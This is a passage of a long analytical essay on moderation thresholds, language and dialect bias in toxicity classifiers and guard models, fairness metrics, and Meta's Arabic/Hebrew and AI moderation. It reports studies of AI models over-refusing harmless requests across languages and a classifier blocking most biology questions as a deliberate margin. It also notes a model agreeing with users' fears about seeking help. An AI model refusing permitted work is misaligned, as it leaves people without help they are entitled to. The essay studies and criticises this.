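Caution can also be applied twice, first in the labels and again in the threshold. In *IndicSafe*, a test of chatbots in 12 South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) told raters to err on the side of caution and label a response unsafe if it felt "60/40 unsafe". Raters could also choose "ambiguous", so the instruction moved some doubtful cases from "ambiguous" to "unsafe". Raters may likewise choose a broad label such as "needs caution" when they are in doubt. Under ProsocialDialog's voting scheme, a remark that one person in ten objects to gets some kind of warning label about 27% of the time, so a classifier trained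 on such labels would learn to score it at about 0.27. An operator who then set the threshold at 0.1 to be careful would flag the remark, even though nine people in ten don't object to it.

### Tests of wrongful refusal

Researchers have mostly measured over-caution in chatbots, by counting refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 handwritten safe prompts. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), its main finding was that models reacted to individual words. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, shares the word "kill" with questions about murder. *OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, expanded the idea to 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. According to *PowerBench* (2026), in both tests, models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the safe ones.

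The best models now refuse very few such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The model refused none of them when developers used it without extra instructions. On Anthropic's website, where it receives safety instructions, it refused 0.34%, but those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%. These figures are averages over Anthropic's own prompts. Separate classifiers can still block requests that the model would answer, and Anthropic expects its cybersecurity classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses.

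Results for other models vary widely by language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three open models before and after extra safety training in many languages. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the models refused on safety grounds. For Olmo, it gives only the rates before the extra training.

| Language | Olmo | Apertus, before | Apertus, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
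|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 6.5 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 44.8 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Basque | 13.5 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Bengali | 44.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.1 |
| Czech | 47.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 |

Refusals also fell in Basque, one of 16 languages the researchers left out of the extra training. Much of the over-caution therefore seems to come from how developers train a model rather than from the language itself. The training used templates, so the gains might be smaller for requests people phrase in their own way.

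Pattnayak and Chowdhuri included 125 harmless questions per language, such as what the capital of Kerala is. Refusal rates across ten models ranged from about 4% to 9%, but Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu and the much smaller Mistral-7B refused 61.6% in Punjabi. Mistral's figure may not reflect caution, because a small model may decline a Punjabi question when it can barely process the language.

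Over-caution varies by language, and it can be worse in English than in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about demographic groups. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, and it refused 17.8% of the English prompts that mentioned a "Black person". The most likely explanation is that its safety training was mostly in English and taught it to react to particular English phrases. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), older models refused requests to remove the hate from hateful texts far more often in Spanish than in Chinese.

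Culturally specific questions are a harder test. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) put survey questions for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as homosexuality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of ordinary ones. One ordinary question was how important family is in your life, and a model that replies "As an AI..." to that isn't necessarily being cautious. The difference of 11.5 percentage points is therefore a better measure of over-caution than either figure alone. It was 37.6 points for ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, and close to zero for GPT-5.

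A model may be justified in refusing to play an Egyptian with a given opinion of gay people, but it has much less reason to refuse to estimate what Egyptians told a survey, because that is a factual question. Zahraei and colleagues found that models refused less, and answered more accurately, when asked how an average person from the country would respond. When models did refuse, the probabilities they gave to each possible answer matched the survey slightly better on average than the answers they gave freely (0.718 compared with 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The models were thus often withholding information at least as accurate as what they provided, although the difference disappeared in a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

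A model can also be over-cautious on one subject and not on another. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) reports that large models such as GPT-5 over-refuse health questions more often than some smaller ones. But *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to each model in each of nine languages, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of them. The older GPT-4o refused eight of the 400 Zulu questions (2%). The two tests probably differ in how risky their questions sound.

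Some low refusal rates may be underestimates. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models often refused indirectly in Farsi, explaining first and declining later. The judge model missed refusals unless they came at the start. Most tests also don't count answers that technically comply but include excessive disclaimers. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tries to account for these.

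Guard models raise more false alarms on difficult prompts. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless prompts. A new guard model flagged only 9.8% and came within one F1 point of the best of the others at detecting harm. A classifier can therefore raise far fewer false alarms without missing much more harm, so operators shouldn't assume that safety requires a high false-alarm rate.

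### The case for caution

The case for a low threshold is strongest for suicide, grooming and threats. A suicidal person may mention suicide only once, and death is irreversible. In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, and early messages such as "You're so mature for your age" can look like kindness. If a platform waits until it is certain, the abuse may already have happened, and the child may be too frightened or attached to report it. A person can write "I'll kill you" as a threat or as a joke. In these cases a miss could easily be 999 times worse than a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.001.

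Anthropic followed the same reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5. It had classifiers block almost all questions about biology because it feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of blocked questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone.

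Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it hasn't given a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, it gave up.

### False alarms can cost lives too

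False alarms caused by caution can harm people as well as annoy them. A mother who writes about her son's suicide may be looking for support, and a block could leave her without it. A teacher who asks how groomers gain a child's trust may want to recognise them. If the chatbot refuses, the teacher may miss the signs, leaving a child less safe.

Such cases raise the threshold. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm and an ordinary false alarm does 1, which gives a threshold of about 0.01. If one false alarm in 20 does as much harm as a miss, the average harm from a false alarm rises to about 6 units, and the threshold to about 0.06. Nobody has measured how often false alarms about suicide or grooming do that much harm, so an operator who sets a very low threshold is guessing that they rarely do.

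*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* argues that these costs belong in the safety record. Its examples include a public service that refuses to answer a lawful question about preventing drug use because the question names drugs, and one that blocks an explanation of discriminatory language because the explanation contains that language.

Over-cautious refusals can keep people from speaking out as well as from getting help. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Someone who wants help writing a protest leaflet may have few other places to ask.

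False alarms probably also weaken the system. In the example with a million messages, a moderator has to open six or seven flagged messages to find one harmful one, and may start dismissing flags too quickly. Some users also already write "unalive" instead of "suicide" to avoid filters, which makes people in danger harder to find.

### Asking instead of blocking

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag, because a milder response makes a false alarm cheaper. Suppose a question such as "Is this a joke between you?" costs a harmless user a tenth as much as a block, but prevents only half of the harm when the message is abusive. For the 100 messages containing "bean-eater", with a miss still nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the costs are:

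| Response | Cost from 88 harmless messages | Cost from 12 abusive messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Block | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Ask a question | 8.8 | 54 | 62.8 |

On these assumptions, asking has the lowest expected loss for any message with a probability of harm between about 0.02 and 0.17. The operator should block messages above that range and let those below it pass. Fewer harmless users have their messages blocked, but more of them have to answer a question, because messages that score between 0.02 and 0.1 would previously have passed.

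Asking a question is especially appropriate in a conversation about suicide, because asking is part of helping. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in some fields, was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. Helping well throughout a long conversation is difficult. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of cases without extra instructions and in 94% with the instructions on Anthropic's website. Its mistakes included agreeing with users' fears about seeking help.

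Asking for clarification works badly when the person answering is dangerous. A groomer will say that he is a family friend, and the question will warn him. A platform could instead show the child a private message about adults who ask for secrecy, which does little harm if the adult is a well-meaning uncle.

A chatbot can also answer the safe part of a request or explain its concern. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than its predecessor did. When a classifier blocks a biology question to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it, so a student with a harmless question still gets some help.

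Doubtful cases usually go to a human reviewer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes classifiers that decline to decide when a score falls in a band around the threshold. An operator can send those cases to a person and widen or narrow the band to suit the number of staff. At one minute each, reviewing the 58,500 flags from a million messages would take 975 hours, and someone in a crisis can't wait for the end of a queue. Reviewers also need cultural knowledge, since a moderator who has never heard of joking clans may take "bean-eater" for abuse and confirm the false alarm.

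## Who bears the false alarms

A moderation system that flags 5% of harmless messages overall can flag some users' harmless messages far more often than others'. Suppose 90% of harmless messages come from people who write in the way the system handles best. The system could flag 3% of those messages and 23% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be 5%.

### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. "She at the library studying" leaves out "is", and "I ain't bothering nobody" has a double negative. Neither sentence is abusive, but if raters too often label messages with this grammar as offensive, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to treat the grammar as a sign of abuse.

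*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) summarises the early research. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five.

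A higher rate of flags doesn't prove a higher false-alarm rate, because one group of tweets might contain more abuse than another. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average score was 0.28 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. The difference suggests more false alarms for African American English, but Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and nobody checked, so it can't show how many of the high scores were mistakes.

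Sap and colleagues had better evidence from an experiment. When they told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from what raters had assumed about the writer.

In 2022 Sap and colleagues compared raters' beliefs with the labels they gave. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would flag Black users' ordinary messages more often and miss more of the abuse aimed at them. Hiring more raters with the same beliefs would make both errors more consistent.

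A shortage of training data can't fully explain this bias. As Sabadin and colleagues point out, English has more training data than any other language, and African American English is a variety of English.

### Anger detectors and chatbot training

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, measured false alarms more directly, though for anger rather than harm. They scored 2.7 million Los Angeles tweets for features of African American English, then had people label the emotions in 875 of them. Only three raters, all African American speakers of the dialect, decided the labels for tweets with many of these features. Such raters are more likely to recognise when "You're a fool" is banter.

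SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and in 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had a false-alarm rate for anger 2.8 times as high on tweets with many dialect features as on those with few, and it missed joy four times as often in the tweets with many.

SpanEmo's rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at scores as low as 0.05. This low threshold can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini, which returned labels directly. The African American raters also weren't reluctant to call a tweet angry, since they found more anger than the other raters did. The models' labels and the other raters' labels both depended more on profanity than the African American raters' labels did. This fits the idea that models learn from people who take swearing at face value.

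The study has two weaknesses. Only one or two people rated each tweet with many dialect features, while a larger, different group rated the other tweets, so some of the gap could come from the labels. The tweets also date from 2010 to 2014. An angry message isn't necessarily harmful, but a system that mistakes banter for anger may well mistake it for abuse too.

Dialect can also affect chatbot training. A reward model scores possible answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one, in both mainstream American English and African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often when the pair was in African American English. The rate fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically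 significant for 12 of the models.

Some of the mistakes were over-cautious. One question was where to euthanise a sick dog. When the answers were in mainstream English, one model correctly preferred a sympathetic answer that recommended talking to a vet, but it preferred a refusal when they were in African American English. Another model was not cautious enough and preferred an answer that revealed a partner's phone PIN.

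Mire and colleagues used software to translate the answers, and speakers of the dialect had rated part of that software's output as only moderately natural. The scores may therefore partly reflect awkward sentences. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to African American English and two showed no significant difference. So the evidence that reward models score the dialect itself lower is mixed.

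### Five systems and eleven languages

To find out whether the same problem affects whole languages, Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on HateCheck, the set of short English test sentences, and on its counterparts in ten other languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences. The five systems were:

- a word list covering more than 50 languages
- an older type of toxicity classifier
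- a small version of the guard model Qwen3Guard
- a larger version of Qwen3Guard
- PolyGuard, a guard model trained for 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, while the harmless ones looked like hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. To do well, a system has to go by what the writer is doing, because the wording is misleading. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise present.

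For each language, they measured AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect system would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't improve it by making the system more or less cautious.

Sabadin and colleagues compared each system with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. The speakers' scores are balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to AUC for yes-or-no answers. The table shows results for the three guard models in six of the languages.

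| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The word list and the toxicity classifier did worse, with no score above 0.64 in any language. Across the five systems and eleven languages, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French. The standard there was low because people disagreed about the sentences, and the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless ones hateful. The fourth exception was PolyGuard in Dutch, which only just avoided falling reliably short.

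The larger models were much better in most languages. Average AUC across nine of them rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it didn't rise at all. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from about 0.2 to about 0.3. A company that replaced the small model with either of the others could accurately report a large average improvement even if its Hindi-speaking users saw no benefit.

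### Why a low false-alarm rate can be a bad sign

The Hindi sentences in the test were in Latin letters, as many people type Hindi online, but the word list's Hindi entries were in the traditional Devanagari script. No entry could match, so the list flagged none of the sentences. Its false-alarm rate for Hindi was 0%, the lowest of any language, but it also missed every hateful sentence.

The guard models had a milder version of the same problem:

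| Language | Larger Qwen3Guard: false alarms | Larger Qwen3Guard: missed hate | PolyGuard: false alarms | PolyGuard: missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

All three guard models had their lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi, but all three also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. The models could barely distinguish hateful Hindi from harmless Hindi and flagged less of both, so the low false-alarm rate does not show that Hindi speakers got the best treatment.

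Missed harms can be disastrous for a community. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2018 assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International later reported that Meta's systems had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

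PolyGuard seems to have both over-flagged and under-flagged Arabic. Its false-alarm rate in Arabic was 69%, higher than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present this as one system both silencing and failing to protect the same people, but their own statistics support only the failure to protect.

### How chance creates gaps

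Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests it on 100 sentences per language. By chance, the measured rate might be 7% in one language and 14% in another. The standard error of each rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or three percentage points, and the highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about three standard errors apart. The auditor should expect a gap of about nine points between the "best" and "worst" languages, even though the true rates are identical.

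Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for different numbers of languages and sentences. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, that appears when there is no real difference.

| Number of languages | 100 sentences each | 400 sentences each | 800 sentences each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing more languages tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest false-alarm rates, so a more thorough audit can make a fair system look less fair. To check for this, auditors can shuffle the results at random among the languages many times and measure the gap each time. If the real gap is no larger than is typical after shuffling, chance could explain it.

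Sabadin and colleagues did this for their own results, shuffling whole groups of similar sentences because a system tends to get such sentences right or wrong together. The word list's false-alarm rates differed by 52.7 points between English and Hindi, compared with 8.5 expected by chance, and the toxicity classifier's differed by 22.6 points, compared with 10.1, so both gaps are real. Chance alone could explain the gaps for PolyGuard (12.3 points, compared with 12.6 expected) and the larger Qwen3Guard (11.2, compared with 11.6).

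The gaps in missed hate were much larger than expected by chance. The gap was 68.6 points for the larger Qwen3Guard, compared with 23.5 expected, and 39.3 points for PolyGuard, compared with 12.7. PolyGuard's gap remained significant when Hindi was excluded. The test therefore gives good evidence that the two stronger guard models protect some language communities less than others, but not that their false alarms fall more heavily on any one community.

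It also doesn't show that their false alarms are evenly spread. Even if the sentences were independent, an auditor would need about 200 per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10%, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. Many of the HateCheck sentences share a template, so they carry less information than the same number of independent sentences would, and a real difference of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

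### Limits of the eleven-language test

PolyGuard's false-alarm rates of 60% come from harmless sentences that Sabadin and colleagues selected because they look hateful. Ordinary conversation contains few such sentences, so the rates don't mean that PolyGuard would flag most of what people write. All three guard models are designed to check requests to a chatbot, and PolyGuard received each sentence as if a user had sent it to a chatbot that hadn't yet replied. A chatbot might reasonably respond with caution to a sentence that a forum should allow, so some of these false alarms may come from using a model for a task it wasn't designed for.

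The sentences are artificial, and the hateful ones come from only about 20 templates per language. Native speakers wrote separate sentences for each language instead of translating a common set, so some languages may have had harder sentences. None of the eleven languages is among those with very little training data, so the test probably understates the worst gaps.

Sabadin founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding is a co-founder and Kingston an adviser. All three declare an interest in persuading the field to define harm by behaviour rather than by words. They used public test sentences and openly available models, and none of Tuteliq's products, so others can check the figures. The interpretation deserves more caution. Five systems did worse than native speakers, but a system could do worse because it handles Arabic poorly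 rather than because it relies on wording. Sabadin and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether a system designed around behaviour would do better.

### Three measures of fairness that conflict

Anyone who wants to say that a classifier treats two communities equally has to choose what should be equal. There are three common candidates:

- **Equal false-alarm rates:** a harmless message has the same chance of a flag in both communities.
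- **Equal miss rates:** a harmful message has the same chance of getting through in both.
- **Equal precision:** a flag has the same chance of being correct in both. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.

A classifier can rarely satisfy all three at once, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose two communities each send 100,000 messages. In the first, 1% of messages are harmful, and in the second, 5% are, perhaps because outsiders have started a campaign of abuse there. In both communities, the classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones.

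| Community | Harmful messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1% harmful) | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Second (5% harmful) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |

The false-alarm and miss rates are equal, but a flag is more than three times as likely to be correct in the second community. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, t the share of harmful messages caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

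precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If the classifier has the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both communities, its precision rises with p, the share of messages that are harmful. Precision is therefore equal in the two communities only if they have the same share of harmful messages or the classifier raises no false alarms.

The operator could still insist on equal precision. Raising the first community's precision to 49% while still catching 90% of harm would require a better classifier, one that cuts the false-alarm rate there from 5% to about 1%. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more harm. The operator could instead lower the second community's precision to 15% by letting its false-alarm rate rise to 26%, but this would make thousands of people worse off and benefit no one.

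The right measure depends on who is asking. People who write harmless messages care about the false-alarm rate, while targets of threats care about the miss rate. Moderators need precision, because they should be much more sceptical of a flag from the first community, where 85% of flags are wrong. The false-alarm rate is the natural measure of who bears the false alarms, provided that the operator also publishes the miss rate. Judged on false alarms alone, the word list that flagged no Hindi messages would rank best.

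All three measures also depend on whose labels count as correct. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 harmless posts in African American English, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If an auditor's raters don't know the dialect and wrongly call 80 of those 100 posts harmful, the audit will show only 20 false alarms among 920 posts, or about 2%. It will also count the other 80 as harm that the classifier caught, so outsiders' labels can make a biased classifier look both fair and effective.

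### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests. One of the best-known cases from a working platform is the moderation of content by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including when it used automation. Meta (2025) says it commissioned a rapid review rather than a full human rights assessment so the work could start quickly.

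BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) carried out the review. It interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, analysed moderation cases in Arabic and Hebrew, and published its report in September 2022. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, summarises the main finding as too much enforcement against Arabic content compared with Hebrew content, and too little against Hebrew content. According to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

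Hebrew was therefore in much the same position as Hindi in the eleven-language test. Without a Hebrew classifier, there were no automated false alarms, but there was no automated detection of threats either. Some of the hostile Hebrew posts were presumably about Palestinians, who may therefore have suffered from both false alarms in Arabic and missed harms in Hebrew.

People made mistakes too. A worker at an outsourcing company put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list because Meta had listed the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade as a terrorist organisation. The block hid the hashtag from search results, although al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, and adds that the company had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge in posts.

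One mistaken removal could also lead to further penalties. BSR found that users accumulated "false" strikes when Meta wrongly removed their posts, and that these strikes then made their other posts less visible. Such penalties magnify differences in false-alarm rates. Suppose a platform restricts anyone who gets three strikes, and two users each write 20 harmless posts. If each mistake is independent, a user with a 5% false-alarm rate has about an 8% chance of reaching three strikes, while a user whose dialect has a 10% rate has about a 32% chance. Mistakes about dialect probably aren't independent, since the same person will keep writing in the same dialect.

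BSR found no intentional bias in the data it reviewed, but found several instances of unintentional bias, which still affected people's rights. In Sissons (2022), *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta's director of human rights committed the company to 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and to parts of four more. By September 2024, Meta (2024) listed 10 as fully implemented and five as in progress. It planned no further updates on the remaining six, four of which it had completed by 2022. Meta also stated that publishing its response didn't mean it accepted BSR's findings.

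### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. According to Meta (2026), the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and "niche subcultures". If that is right, it should help people whose language or dialect the older systems handled worst. Meta also said that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, including appeals against losing an account.

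AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, adds that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, and that its models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers misjudged a dialect, the models could learn the same mistake.

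In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. In November, several Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the new arrangement was a mess. They said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said mistakes had become harder to fix. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a *Guardian* passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

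Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. It also said that users could appeal.

These accounts are compatible. Employees who deal with complaints hear about a system's failures but rarely about the posts it handled correctly, so they can't easily judge whether mistakes have become more common overall. Meta can measure that, but its figure averages all the decisions in its tests, and the employees complained mainly about some of those decisions.

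Both could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 90,000 decisions in English and 10,000 in Amharic, and get 1% wrong in each language.

| | Mistakes by humans | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (90,000 decisions) | 900 | 670 | −26% |
| Amharic (10,000 decisions) | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The AI could make 13% fewer mistakes on average while making twice as many in Amharic, or it could improve in Amharic too. Meta's average fits either case. To tell which is true, outsiders would need the number of mistakes in each language, with false alarms and missed harms counted separately. They would also need to know who decided what counted as a mistake.

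Counts of removals can't settle the question either. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. But some of those takedowns may have been correct, and a monitoring group hears about more cases as it becomes better known.

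### People who change how they write

Some people try to avoid false alarms by changing their language before they post. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American English described switching to mainstream English in advance to get better results from chatbots and speech recognition. The speakers found this frustrating, and some felt the technology treated them as outsiders. The interviews weren't about moderation, where a mistake can cause someone to lose an account rather than get a bad transcript. It is reasonable to infer that people switch at least as much there.

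A platform can't easily measure self-censorship, because its records don't include the posts that people decided not to write. Self-censorship can even reduce the number of false alarms it records. Suppose speakers of a dialect write 1,000 harmless posts a day and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, or 100 posts. They then switch to the mainstream variety for half of their posts, and the classifier flags only 5% of those. It now raises 50 false alarms on the dialect posts and 25 on the others. The recorded total for these users falls by 25%, although the classifier is as biased as before.

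## Ways to vary the rules and challenge the decisions

An operator can change how the system decides instead of leaving users to change how they write. The operator can keep raters' disagreements in the training data, add local norms, let each community write its own policy, or make wrong decisions easier to overturn.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Suppose again that 58 of 100 raters object to the messages about Grandma's letter: 70% of the 80 raters in group A, but only 10% of the 20 in group B. A company that keeps the majority label trains its classifier to output 1, meaning "harmful". It could instead train the classifier to predict the share of raters who object. The usual training penalty is

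L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of raters who object and p is the classifier's output. The penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the classifier learns to output 0.58 for this exchange. Majority voting rounds q up to 1 before training. A company that saved its raters' individual votes can train on q instead without hiring anyone, and its moderators could then review messages that score between, say, 0.3 and 0.7.

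The output still doesn't show who objects. A remark that 58% of each group dislikes gets the same 0.58 as the letter, which divides the groups sharply. The share of objectors also isn't a probability of harm, so an operator can't simply put it into a cost formula. A joke that 30% of people would object to doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of hurting somebody.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a message. The operator chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six people from each group. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their votes, repeats the draw many times and returns the typical verdict. With six jurors from each group, an average of 4.8 out of 12 would object to the letter, so the usual label is "harmless". With nine jurors from group A and three from group B, the average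 is 6.6 and the usual label is "harmful".

When Gordon and colleagues had practitioners choose their own juries, the choices changed 14% of the labels. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show that the new labels were better, because there is no neutral standard for judging the disputed cases.

Jury learning prevents a company from outvoting group B by accident. The company has to decide who sits on the jury, and critics who can see that choice can object to it. But an operator can pick a lenient jury to reduce complaints or a strict one to avoid bad publicity. The method also needs enough real raters from each group. If only three people from group B have rated anything, all six of its seats depend on those three. Language models have so far been poor substitutes for real raters.

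More recent projects have collected labels with this problem in mind. *ModelCitizens* (2025) gathered 40,000 judgements of 6,800 posts, from people inside and outside the groups the posts discuss. Models trained on these judgements did better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, on the project's own test data.

A simpler method is to add a label for disagreement. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on material from seven Southeast Asian countries. For one part of the test, four people labelled each request about a local taboo, and the researchers marked a request "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. Criticism of Thailand's royal family is one example. Insulting the family has legal consequences, and some Thais also find criticism inappropriate, although it isn't illegal.

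The three guard models that the researchers examined more closely mostly scored such items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so an operator can't rely on these models' scores to find the cases that divide people. Tasawong and colleagues also had to fit the third label, "sensitive", into a two-label system, so they counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. An operator would face the same problem unless the "sensitive" label led to its own action, such as human review.

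### Supplying the local norm

Better labels don't help with a custom that the classifier has never encountered, but somebody could tell it the custom. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael finishes all the food on his plate at a dinner party to show how much he likes it. This counts as wrong in Egypt because the study's guide advises guests there to leave a little food. Each model judged the story after receiving the country's name, the country and a general value such as appreciation of the host, or the exact rule.

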